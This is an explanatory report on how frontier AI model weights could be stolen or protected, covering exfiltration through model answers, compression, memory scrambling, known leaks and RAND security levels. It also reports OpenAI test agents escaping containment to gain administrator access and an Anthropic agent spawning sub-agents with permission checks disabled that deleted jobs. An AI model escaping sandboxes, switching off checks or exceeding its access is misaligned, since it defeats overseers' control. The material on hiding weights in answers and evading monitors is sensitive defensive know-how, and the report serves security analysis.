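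Two slips in the paper affect how to read this result. It says the service in its example sends "1000Gb" a day, which strictly means gigabits. That is only 125 gigabytes, so a 1-terabyte model would take 8 days to leave. The paper gives one day, so the intended unit must be gigabytes. The paper also gives two values for the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the system wrongly flags. The abstract gives 10⁻², or 1%, and the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%. At 1%, a 500-token answer would contain five false alarms on average, while at 0.01% only one such answer in twenty would contain any. The paper's charts show the rate in per cent, so 0.01% is the more likely reading.

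The 0.5% is an upper bound, and a real attacker would probably achieve less. To reach it, the attacker would have to control every answer, and an accomplice outside would need to know the seeds and be able to predict the model's probabilities. But the bound itself depends on several conditions:

- The checking server is honest and runs its code correctly.
- The logs are complete, and nobody can alter them.
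- The attacker can neither predict nor influence which answers the server will check.
- The checking server does not become another way out for the weights.
- The attacker cannot choose or bias the random numbers.

The first of these is probably the hardest to meet, because whoever broke into the inference servers may be able to break into the checking server too. The paper suggests running the checking server on separate equipment under a different team, or cutting it off from the network almost entirely. The paper also assumes that the attacker cannot signal by other means, such as the timing of messages. The largest model tested has about a hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K3, and the experiments did not cover speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. Some versions of that technique might make more tokens count as acceptable,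 which would give the attacker more tokens to signal with.

Combining upload limits with answer checking does not multiply their effects. In the worked example, checking leaves the attacker 5 gigabytes a day. If the company also compresses its answers to a tenth of their size, B falls from 1,000 to 100 gigabytes, but the number of acceptable answers stays the same. The attacker can therefore still send 5 gigabytes a day, now 5% of the traffic, and the theft still takes 200 days. The tighter cap does help against an attacker who doesn't mind being discovered and wants to send as much as possible before the security team reacts.

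### How small can a thief make the weights?

Compression also helps a thief by reducing the amount of data to move. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) observe that companies compress models only as far as they can while still running them efficiently, usually to no less than a quarter of their original size. A thief can compress a model further, accept a copy that barely works, and repair it later with more training at a small fraction of the original cost.

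The researchers tested this on two small open models, whose weights normally take up 16 bits each. They measured the repaired copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Approximate size | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | Original | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 1/8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 1/14 | 54.9 |
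| | 0.58 | 1/28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | Original | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 1/5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 1/7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 1/11 | 48.5 |

The smaller model's results support the paper's claim that a thief can shrink weights about sixteenfold with little loss, but the larger model lost five points at a fifth of its size and 22 points at an eleventh. This may be because the larger model got only 50 million tokens of further training to repair the damage, against a billion for the smaller one. The paper's highest figures, of 100-fold compression and more, have even less support. They come from a 70-billion-parameter model whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals. Brown and colleagues did not run full evaluations on that model, so nobody knows how well such a copy would work.

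The time saved by compression also depends on how many bits the weights already use. Kimi K3's developers store most of its weights in about 4.25 bits each, so compressing them to 1.15 bits would reduce the file to a little over a quarter of its size, rather than the fourteenth achievable from 16 bits. In the worked example, with r at 0.005, compression to a quarter cuts the theft from 200 days to 50, and compression to a sixteenth cuts it to 12 or 13.

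Brown and colleagues also estimate how long a complete theft would take. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes, and an attacker who already controls the server but can send data only inside normal answers. The attacker can receive the answers of up to 200,000 accounts, 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can use a tenth of the data in them. Compression reduces the file to 1/32 of its size. Their formula then gives the following times, depending on what the service produces for an average user:

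| Daily output per user | Time without compression | Time with compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output affects these times more than compression does. Images, speech and video often come from separate modules, so a fairly cheap defence may be to run the language model on servers that can send only text and produce the media on other machines. An attacker on the language-model servers would then face the limits in the first row. The compressed times are also optimistic for the thief, because 1/32 of the original size means half a bit per weight, and even the smaller test model lost more than eight points at that level.

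An attacker also has to stay hidden for the whole period. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of discovering the theft each day, a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. Brown and colleagues assume that *p* is 0.1%, which gives the 188-day theft an 83% chance of success. At 1% a day, the chance falls to 15%. Their model leaves out that a busier attacker may be easier to detect, and that somebody might notice the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's own servers.

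The same paper tests three changes to the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made its weights only 3 to 10% harder to compress. The second change regularly rearranges the weights without affecting the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. An attacker can partly reverse this. The researchers easily got a single rearranged layer working again, but recovering a whole model was much harder. The most promising change was a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. That was a mild test, because the thief in the paper might use a billion tokens of repair training, and the researchers did not deliberately try to remove the mark. A watermark cannot prevent theft, but it can help a company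 prove that a model is stolen and find out which of its sites leaked.

### Copying weights from a chip's memory

All these estimates are for moving weights out of the data centre. Data moves much faster inside it. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) estimates that copying 48 gigabytes out of a graphics chip's memory takes about 45 seconds. The paper considers companies that run their models on rented chips, where an attack may come from another customer's machine, another chip on the same internal network, or a probe attached to the hardware. The attacker sees only raw, unlabelled memory, but can work out which numbers belong where because standard software stores a model's layers in order and in large unbroken blocks.

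To make stolen weights harder to reassemble, the program CloakLM loads a model's layers in a random sequence, scatters their pieces across the chip's memory and can reshuffle them while the model is running. It also fills the spare capacity of the link between the chip and its host computer with meaningless traffic, which raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes. In one test, researchers reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model from raw memory in about eight hours. With CloakLM running, they could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in that time.

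The overhead is small. Loading takes about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, so a model the size of Kimi K3 would take nearly half an hour longer to load over a single link. The added time would be shorter if many chips loaded in parallel. Each reshuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per chip. Jain and colleagues measured no delay in the model's answers between reshuffles.

CloakLM protects against only a narrow group of attackers. It assumes that the computer running the model is trustworthy, while the studies of upload limits, answer checking and compression all assume that an attacker has taken it over. Such an attacker can look up where each piece of the model is. The scrambled numbers are still the real weights, so a better method of reassembly might recover them from an old copy. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not impossible. They tested models of up to 30 billion parameters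 and only simulated the attack that uses a hardware probe.

### Thefts that avoid the limits

The formula applies only to thieves who send the whole weight file through a channel that the defender measures. A company may keep encrypted backups of its weights on less well-guarded systems. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* points out that a thief who has taken such a backup needs only the key from the main servers. A key is too small for any upload limit to stop. The same paper relies on other defences to secure developers' own connections, since an employee with valid credentials may be able to copy a complete model to outside storage.

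Size also doesn't protect small additions to a model. Many organisations adapt a public model with a private adapter, an extra set of weights that may be only 100 megabytes. Rinberg's post estimates that if an office sends out 1 gigabyte a day, a thief could take its adapter in 2.4 hours.

Upload limits would not stop a bribed employee or an intruder from carrying the weights out on a drive, but they might help if a state seized a whole data centre. In a scenario Rinberg sketches in the discussion of the post, soldiers who controlled the chips would be unable to send the weights away quickly, and enclosures that destroy the chips when opened would keep the soldiers from removing the hardware, which would give the owner time to retake the site. Purpose-built secure data centres could include such measures but are expensive and slow to build.

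An attacker may not need to move the weights at all. Redwood Research's post notes that someone who has taken over an inference server could run the model there without monitoring and send out only the answers. Greenblatt considered this less harmful than stealing the weights, since the owner can end it by regaining control of the server, but it could still do great damage in the meantime. A short answer, such as a working attack on another company's software, would pass through even a very strict upload limit.

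## Have a leading model's weights ever been stolen?

As of early December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. Restricted model weights have leaked at least twice, both times after the developer had given copies to outsiders. In the other well-known incidents, the culprits got technical know-how or access to a running model.

| Incident | What got out | Who was responsible | How it came out | Weights involved? |
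|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Designs for chips, data-centre systems and software | Linwei Ding, an employee | Google investigated after a suspicious upload and a public sales pitch | No |
| OpenAI's staff forum, early 2023 | Employees' discussions of designs | A hacker, apparently acting alone | Press report more than a year later | No |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Four complete models | An unidentified person | Public download link | Yes |
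| Mistral's "Miqu", January 2024 | A compressed copy of an older model | A customer's employee | Public upload | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model | A small online group | The group showed a news agency | None reported |

### Two leaks of restricted weights

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. It published the code for running them but gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March, about a week after the announcement, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights of all four models, about 235 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who did not need to break into Meta because every approved researcher could download a full copy.

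Meta asked some websites to remove the files, but people had already shared them. Within about another week, programmers had the smallest version running on an ordinary laptop. Meta kept giving researchers access, and in July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

The second leak also began with a legitimate copy. In late January 2024, a user of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu without explaining where it came from. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark.

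In both leaks, a developer had given weights to other organisations, and one careless or disloyal person among the recipients was enough to leak them. This is useful evidence about the risk of sharing weights, but not good evidence about whether an outsider could break into a company that keeps its best weights to itself.

### Two thefts of know-how

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and took details of how the company designs its technology. According to The New York Times, which first reported the breach in July 2024, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told employees and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with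 no ties to a foreign government.

The case of Linwei Ding is much better documented because it went to trial. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres, so he had legitimate access to many of the designs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding started uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and had uploaded more than 1,000 a year later. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but Ding avoided immediate detection by copying material into a note-taking application on a company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those.

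The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer was of infrastructure secrets. The indictment lists seven categories of stolen trade secrets, none of which consists of model weights. Three cover Google's own AI chip, the TPU: its internal specifications, the machines and systems built around it, and the software that manages them. Two cover Google's systems and software for graphics chips, and the last two cover a custom network card and its software. Ding's method would hardly have worked for model weights. He stole more than 2,000 pages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, which is a tiny amount of data compared with a frontier model's weights. The designs could not have given anyone a copy of Google's Gemini models, but they might have helped a competitor build the kind of data centre in which Google trains and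 runs them. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google did not discover the main theft until 19 months after the first upload. In early December 2023 it noticed that Ding, who was in China, had uploaded more files. Ding told an investigator that they were evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. He did not mention the 1,000 earlier files. Google then learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It searched his network history and found the earlier files around 29 December. Google also discovered that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance, at Ding's request, so that he seemed to be at work in the United States.

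In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. The Justice Department announced it as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Seven months later the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts. Prosecutors had too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

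The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller also reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. The maximum was ten years for each count, but the sentence exceeded the recommended range of zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too lenient, according to Rosen's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned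 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Access to a model without its weights

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that it offered only to a restricted set of users. A small group of outsiders gained access the same day. According to The Next Web's account of a Bloomberg News investigation, the group gathers information about unreleased models on a private chat channel and apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. One member worked as a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and the guess drew on details of Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up involved in training AI. The group had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks, but it had used the model regularly since the first day and still had access when Bloomberg published the story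 on 21 April.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence of activity beyond its suppliers or of any effect on its own systems, according to a company statement printed in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. The wording suggests that Anthropic may have learned of the access from journalists rather than from its own monitoring.

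The group could send requests to Mythos and read the answers, but there is no reported evidence that it had the weights. Anthropic could therefore end the access by closing the route the group used. Such access can still do great damage while it lasts, as can hijacking an inference server.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is evidence about how well a leading developer isolates its internal systems. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that AI agents it was testing had escaped the environments meant to contain them and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The agents also obtained credentials for several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's published summary leaves open whether they reached any weights, though the company later quarantined the weights of the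 model mainly responsible and tightened access to weights.

### How much the lack of a known theft proves

The absence of a known theft proves very little. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original file in place, and the model keeps working as before. The owner finds out only by noticing the copying or finding the copy.

In most of the known cases, the people responsible gave themselves away. Two put the weights on the public internet. The Mythos group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Ding pitched a company to investors, and without that pitch Google might have taken even longer to find the 1,000 files, or might never have looked. An intelligence service that wanted weights for its own use would do none of these things, so the public record overrepresents thieves who were careless or wanted attention. This fits what national security experts told RAND about the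 secrecy of top state operations.

A victim that notices a theft may also keep quiet. OpenAI kept quiet about the forum intrusion for more than a year, and few companies have a legal duty to report a theft of weights. Disclosure might also alarm investors and customers. A government that learned of a theft through its own spying might keep it secret to protect its sources.

A short calculation shows how much depends on the chance of discovery. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the record, that someone has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. Let *d* be the probability that such a theft would have become public by now. If no theft has become public, the probability that one has happened is

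*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose *p* is 30%. If victims notice half of all thefts and a fifth of those become public, *d* is 10%, and the silence lowers the probability only to about 28%. If *d* were 90%, the same silence would lower it to about 4%. Nobody knows either number, but the cases above give little reason to think *d* is high for a careful state.

The chance of discovery is probably higher for a company that wanted to sell a stolen model. Many customers would use the model, rivals would test it, and its answers might resemble the original's closely enough to arouse suspicion, as Miqu's did. Some indirect evidence also points against a theft of this kind. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of using distillation on a large scale to extract abilities from American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale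 AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company that already had the weights could have generated the same answers on its own computers, without creating accounts that the developer might detect. Kimi K3 did poorly on the Chrome flaws compared with the best closed models, which also suggests that Moonshot had no such model to learn from.

This evidence is weaker for state agencies, because an agency that stole a model could give it to its own hackers or analysts and never share it with the country's AI companies. Those companies would keep distilling American models and releasing weaker ones.

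## How well are weights guarded now, and what would stop a state?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic remained highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state-backed hackers. Security reviews had put both companies at or just below SL3, the RAND level for stopping crime syndicates and insiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

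*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes two former officials on the record. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's security practices, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that China could overcome much stronger defences. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on cybersecurity did not match how they talk about risk, and that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

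Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report. Reviewers without that access may miss weaknesses as well as secret defences, so Anthropic's objection makes the ratings less certain but does not show that they are too low.

### What Anthropic says about its own defences

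Anthropic had already conceded most of this in a risk report dated 14 August. It described sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could stop them.

RAND leaves defending against states to SL4 and SL5, but it expects a company at SL3 to stop most insiders. Rosen said that Anthropic does not fully meet SL3, and Anthropic comes close to saying so itself by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers it claims to stop.

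Until May 2025, the exclusion in Anthropic's policy covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", people whom a foreign government had recruited or coerced. On 14 May 2025, the company extended it to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic (2026) lists this change as a minor revision in the policy's public history. Later that month, the company announced that it had activated ASL-3, the standard it still applies.

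Some critics doubt that Anthropic can stop even the attackers its security commitments still cover. These include criminal groups, terrorists and corporate espionage teams, as well as states that attack many targets at once with known techniques. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that this list must cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic runs its models on cloud companies' computers, so a team inside one of them would start with access that ordinary hackers lack. It is debatable whether Anthropic meant to promise protection against its own hosts, and a host caught stealing would lose far more than one customer, but Anthropic still depends on its hosts' security.

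Anthropic said in 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the risk report, lists the ten that Anthropic singled out. Besides limits on outbound data, they include:

- approval by a second person before anyone gets access to weights
- a list of permitted programs, with all others blocked
- physical security keys for logging in
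- hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts
- central monitoring that looks for unusual activity

Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, but removed them from the public version without indicating which controls they concern.

The same commentary describes a monitoring failure at Anthropic. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. No monitoring system covered any of these agents, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Nothing suggests that the agents touched any weights, but an agent that copied data instead of deleting it would have left a much less obvious trace. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident,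 but its automated monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

The risk report also appears to give Anthropic's account of how outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key. The model was accessible for about two weeks before Anthropic learned of it and cut off the access within 90 minutes.

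Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. And as the company makes it harder to misuse its models through ordinary accounts, or to train rival models on their answers, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

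### What the companies have promised

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The gap is widest for the most dangerous models.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better them | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
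| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | "Moonshot" security research, and central logs of all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, plus controls that bind even the chief executive |

Anthropic promises to follow the recommendations in the last column only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Until February 2026, its policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which explains the change, cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against states was "currently not possible" and would need help from the national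 security community. The moonshot projects had begun by April 2026.

Even the recommendation may be too weak for a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic wants to be sure that no group, including one backed by a top state, could use such a model's stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. But SL4 stops only most *standard* operations by leading states, and a model that could speed up a country's entire AI programme is an obvious target for a top-priority one, which would call for SL5. Anthropic lets the required level vary with the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Members of such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats, so an agreement that China joined and kept could reduce how much security a company needs, but no such agreement exists.

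Google DeepMind also uses RAND's levels. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. Google DeepMind has also argued that one developer's precautions are worth much less if others don't take them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead sets the company's own standard, which requires strong security controls for models with "High" capabilities. For models with more dangerous "Critical" capabilities, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate controls. That is the firmest wording of the three, but OpenAI itself decides when a model has reached the threshold and which controls are adequate.

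### What SL4 and SL5 require

Most SL4 and SL5 measures are stricter versions of ones companies already use. In 2024, RAND also called for research on three things that did not yet exist in usable form: physical limits on the data that can leave a network containing weights, completely isolated networks for training and research, and hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights.

One safeguard is to limit who can access the weights. In 2024 Anthropic planned to grant access only temporarily, with the fewest possible permissions and another employee's approval. At the highest security levels, no one, including system administrators, should be able to read or move the weights alone, so an attacker would have to corrupt several people at once.

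**Isolated networks.** Anthropic divides its network into segments so that an intruder in one cannot easily get into another. Full isolation means having no internet connection, which is hard on researchers because they constantly download outside software and data and increasingly work with AI agents that do the same. Isolation also does not stop malicious code that arrives inside an approved update or on a USB device.

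**Encryption in use.** Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file to use it. Confidential computing also keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside the processor. Before the weights' owner sends the decryption key, the processor proves what software it is running by signing a statement with its own secret key, a step called attestation. A hacker who controls the operating system should then see only encrypted data.

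In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a physical attack that breaks this protection using a device that costs less than $1,000 to build. The team placed the device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Because the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result, they could recognise patterns and work out the processor's secret signing keys. An attacker with those keys can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one and receive data meant only for protected machines. The attack also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips.

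Manufacturers of confidential computing products generally say that these do not protect against someone who can tamper with the hardware. Confidential computing is therefore most useful against remote hackers. Against a state that can bribe a technician or intercept a delivery, it works only if the building is well guarded and the suppliers are trustworthy.

**Vetted staff.** Governments protect their secrets partly through security clearances, which involve a long investigation of a person's finances, relationships and foreign ties. In his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, former OpenAI policy adviser Miles Brundage notes that many crucial employees of US AI companies are not US citizens, so requiring everyone at those companies to hold a clearance could destroy the advantage the rule was supposed to protect. A company could instead vet only the few people with access to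 the weights or the systems around them.

**Supply-chain checks.** A frontier developer depends on chips, network equipment, cloud services and thousands of pieces of outside software. In 2024 Anthropic planned to scan every incoming software package, require records of where each came from and buy laptops directly from vetted manufacturers. Such checks mostly catch known problems. If a state can alter a chip or a widely used program before it reaches the company, the change is much harder to detect. The strictest approach is therefore to use as few components as possible and examine each thoroughly.

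Anthropic's 2024 plans also included decoys, such as files of fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open one, so any attempt is strong evidence of an intruder. Decoys are cheap, and they help reveal thefts that are hard to notice because they leave the original file untouched.

### A data centre built for SL5

In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a way to reach SL5 for at least some models. It describes a purpose-built facility that only runs finished models. The design aims to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the weights, as well as users' data, with security measures at every level from the overall plan of the building down to the circuits.

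The first part of the design is strict **partitioning**. The facility is divided into zones, and an attacker who breaks into one should not gain control of another. For example, the zone that receives users' requests does not need to hold the weights.

The second is the **data diode**, a link that carries data in only one direction. A common version is an optical cable with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. No software flaw can make data flow backwards, because the receiving end has no hardware to send it. A model has to receive requests and send answers, so it needs at least one link for each. An intruder would then lose the ordinary two-way connection that hackers use to explore a system, give it commands and see the results.

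Diodes do not stop someone from hiding pieces of the weights in the model's answers, since answers travel in the permitted direction. A facility that uses diodes still needs to limit and check what goes out.

The third is **formal verification** of the rules the zones use to exchange messages. This means proving mathematically that a component meets its specification for every possible input, not just the inputs tried in testing. Such proofs become much harder as a component grows, which is one reason to leave unneeded features out of the design. A proof also covers only what its specification describes, so a proof that assumes nobody has altered the chip gives no protection against someone who has.

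RAND believes that developers can build such a centre today with proven technology. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet defend an internet-connected model from the most capable states. The two views are consistent because the new design gives up most of the convenience of an online service. Its connections are limited, its software is fixed and few people may enter. A model inside could not freely browse the web or use outside tools the way many AI agents do. Its owner could not update it every few weeks, and staff would have to replace broken chips under guard. RAND therefore recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

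Such a centre protects only the copy inside it. If the copies used for training or for ordinary customers stay at SL3, a thief will go after those. A developer could get the full benefit only for a model trained in equally secure surroundings and never released elsewhere. Nobody has published a comparable design for training.

The SL5 Task Force, the group of security specialists that drafted the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, wants companies to be able to adopt SL5 by the time they need it. Starting early matters because custom hardware and secure buildings take years, unlike changes to login rules, which a company can make in a day. A company that waits until its models are obviously worth a state's top-priority effort will have to protect them with whatever is already in place.

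### Why companies hesitate

Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would require companies to isolate their systems, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can see. All of these measures would slow the development of new models. If fewer people can work with a model or know how it was made, fewer people can improve it. The expense is a smaller problem than the delay, since companies that spend billions on computing can afford guards and locked rooms.

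Brundage estimated in 2025 that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. If a company is three months ahead and its rivals keep their pace, a measure that slows its research by 10% sets it back about 1.2 months a year, so the lead lasts two and a half years. A 50% slowdown ends the lead in six months. Brundage considered a slowdown of that size "simply untenable" for a company, but thought most individual measures would slow research far less. The problem arises when a company adopts all of them at once.

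The company also bears only part of the harm from a theft. If a state steals a model and keeps quiet, the developer may never know, and its customers will stay. The harm falls on whoever the state later attacks with the model's help. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend less on security than would be best for everyone, even if it takes the risk seriously.

Anthropic makes a related argument against acting alone. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, it reasons, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. This is a reasonable argument against pausing, but a weaker one against security measures that delay work by a few weeks. It also suits a company that wants to keep competing. Anthropic has itself adopted more than 100 controls without waiting for its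 rivals, so developers can evidently take some security measures alone despite competition.

Beyond that point, Rosen and Brundage both want government help. Rosen thinks AI companies would benefit from classified assessments of the threats they face and from the government's specialists. Brundage wants public money for shared tools, so that each company does not have to develop its own. The first priority is confidential computing, which in early 2025 did not yet work at the scale of a production model and had not been tested enough. To support it, Brundage suggested research grants, tax credits for chipmakers and a promise to consider confidential computing features when awarding government contracts. The second priority is free, well-documented software that lets employees use and adapt a model without being able to copy it. Neuberger would go further and make better security compulsory.

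### Can anything stop a state's top priority?

Some people think all this effort to protect weights is futile. Brundage calls them "security doomers" and presents their case fairly. An attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. States will also spend enormous sums on a target that matters. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost about $1 billion and worked despite Iran's serious efforts to protect the plant. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. AI companies are younger than these victims, change their systems faster and employ people who complain about two-step login.

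News published on the same day as the ratings supports the doomers. US officials suspect that hackers linked to China used AI tools to break into several government agencies, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The targets included sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. If agencies with classified knowledge of the attackers cannot keep them out, a company with ordinary defences probably can't either.

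Brundage's main reply is that a company can accept that many research ideas will leak and concentrate on protecting the weights, which are much easier to confine. The doomers' examples are mostly attacks on big, open systems with thousands of users, whereas weights could be kept in a more closed system with a few narrow channels for requests and answers.

Brundage gives two examples of valuable things that people protect while still using them. Nuclear weapons must be ready at short notice, but nobody is known to have stolen one and used it. The private keys behind secure websites would be worth billions to a thief, and billions of people rely on them, but their owners routinely keep them safe.

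Neither comparison is perfect. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a frontier model answers millions of requests a day. It also has to be spread across many chips that constantly exchange data, whereas a private key fits inside a single tamper-resistant device. Secure storage also does not stop an intruder from using the model in place, much as the DigiNotar intruders issued false certificates from the company's own systems.

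Brundage's most persuasive point is that defences do not have to be perfect if they make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. If one operation costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, a thief who keeps trying will spend an average of *C*/*p* for each success. Attackers in RAND's top category spend up to $1 billion on an operation. At $1 billion per attempt, a stolen model would cost them an average of $1.25 billion if the chance of success were 80%, and $10 billion if it were 10%. The higher figure is twice what OpenAI spent on computing for all its research and development in 2024.

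This calculation applies best to a state that could build a similar model itself. A government that cannot get enough advanced chips lacks that option and may be willing to pay $10 billion. It may also want the model now rather than in two years. Several developers have models of similar quality, so a state can target the least protected one. If a single company moves from SL3 to SL5 while its closest competitors stay where they are, the state can steal from a competitor instead and lose perhaps a few months of progress.

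## What if an attacker alters the weights instead?

An intruder who gains access to a developer's weights could alter them instead of stealing them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) examine this threat in *AI Integrity*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. It covers secret or unauthorised changes to a model's weights, its training data and the systems that train and run it. Such changes could affect many people. In a survey the paper cites, 64% of US federal employees used AI at least several times a week.

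### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide integrity attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion includes political bias, backdoors (hidden behaviours that only a certain trigger activates) and secret loyalties.

| Attack | What the altered model does | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
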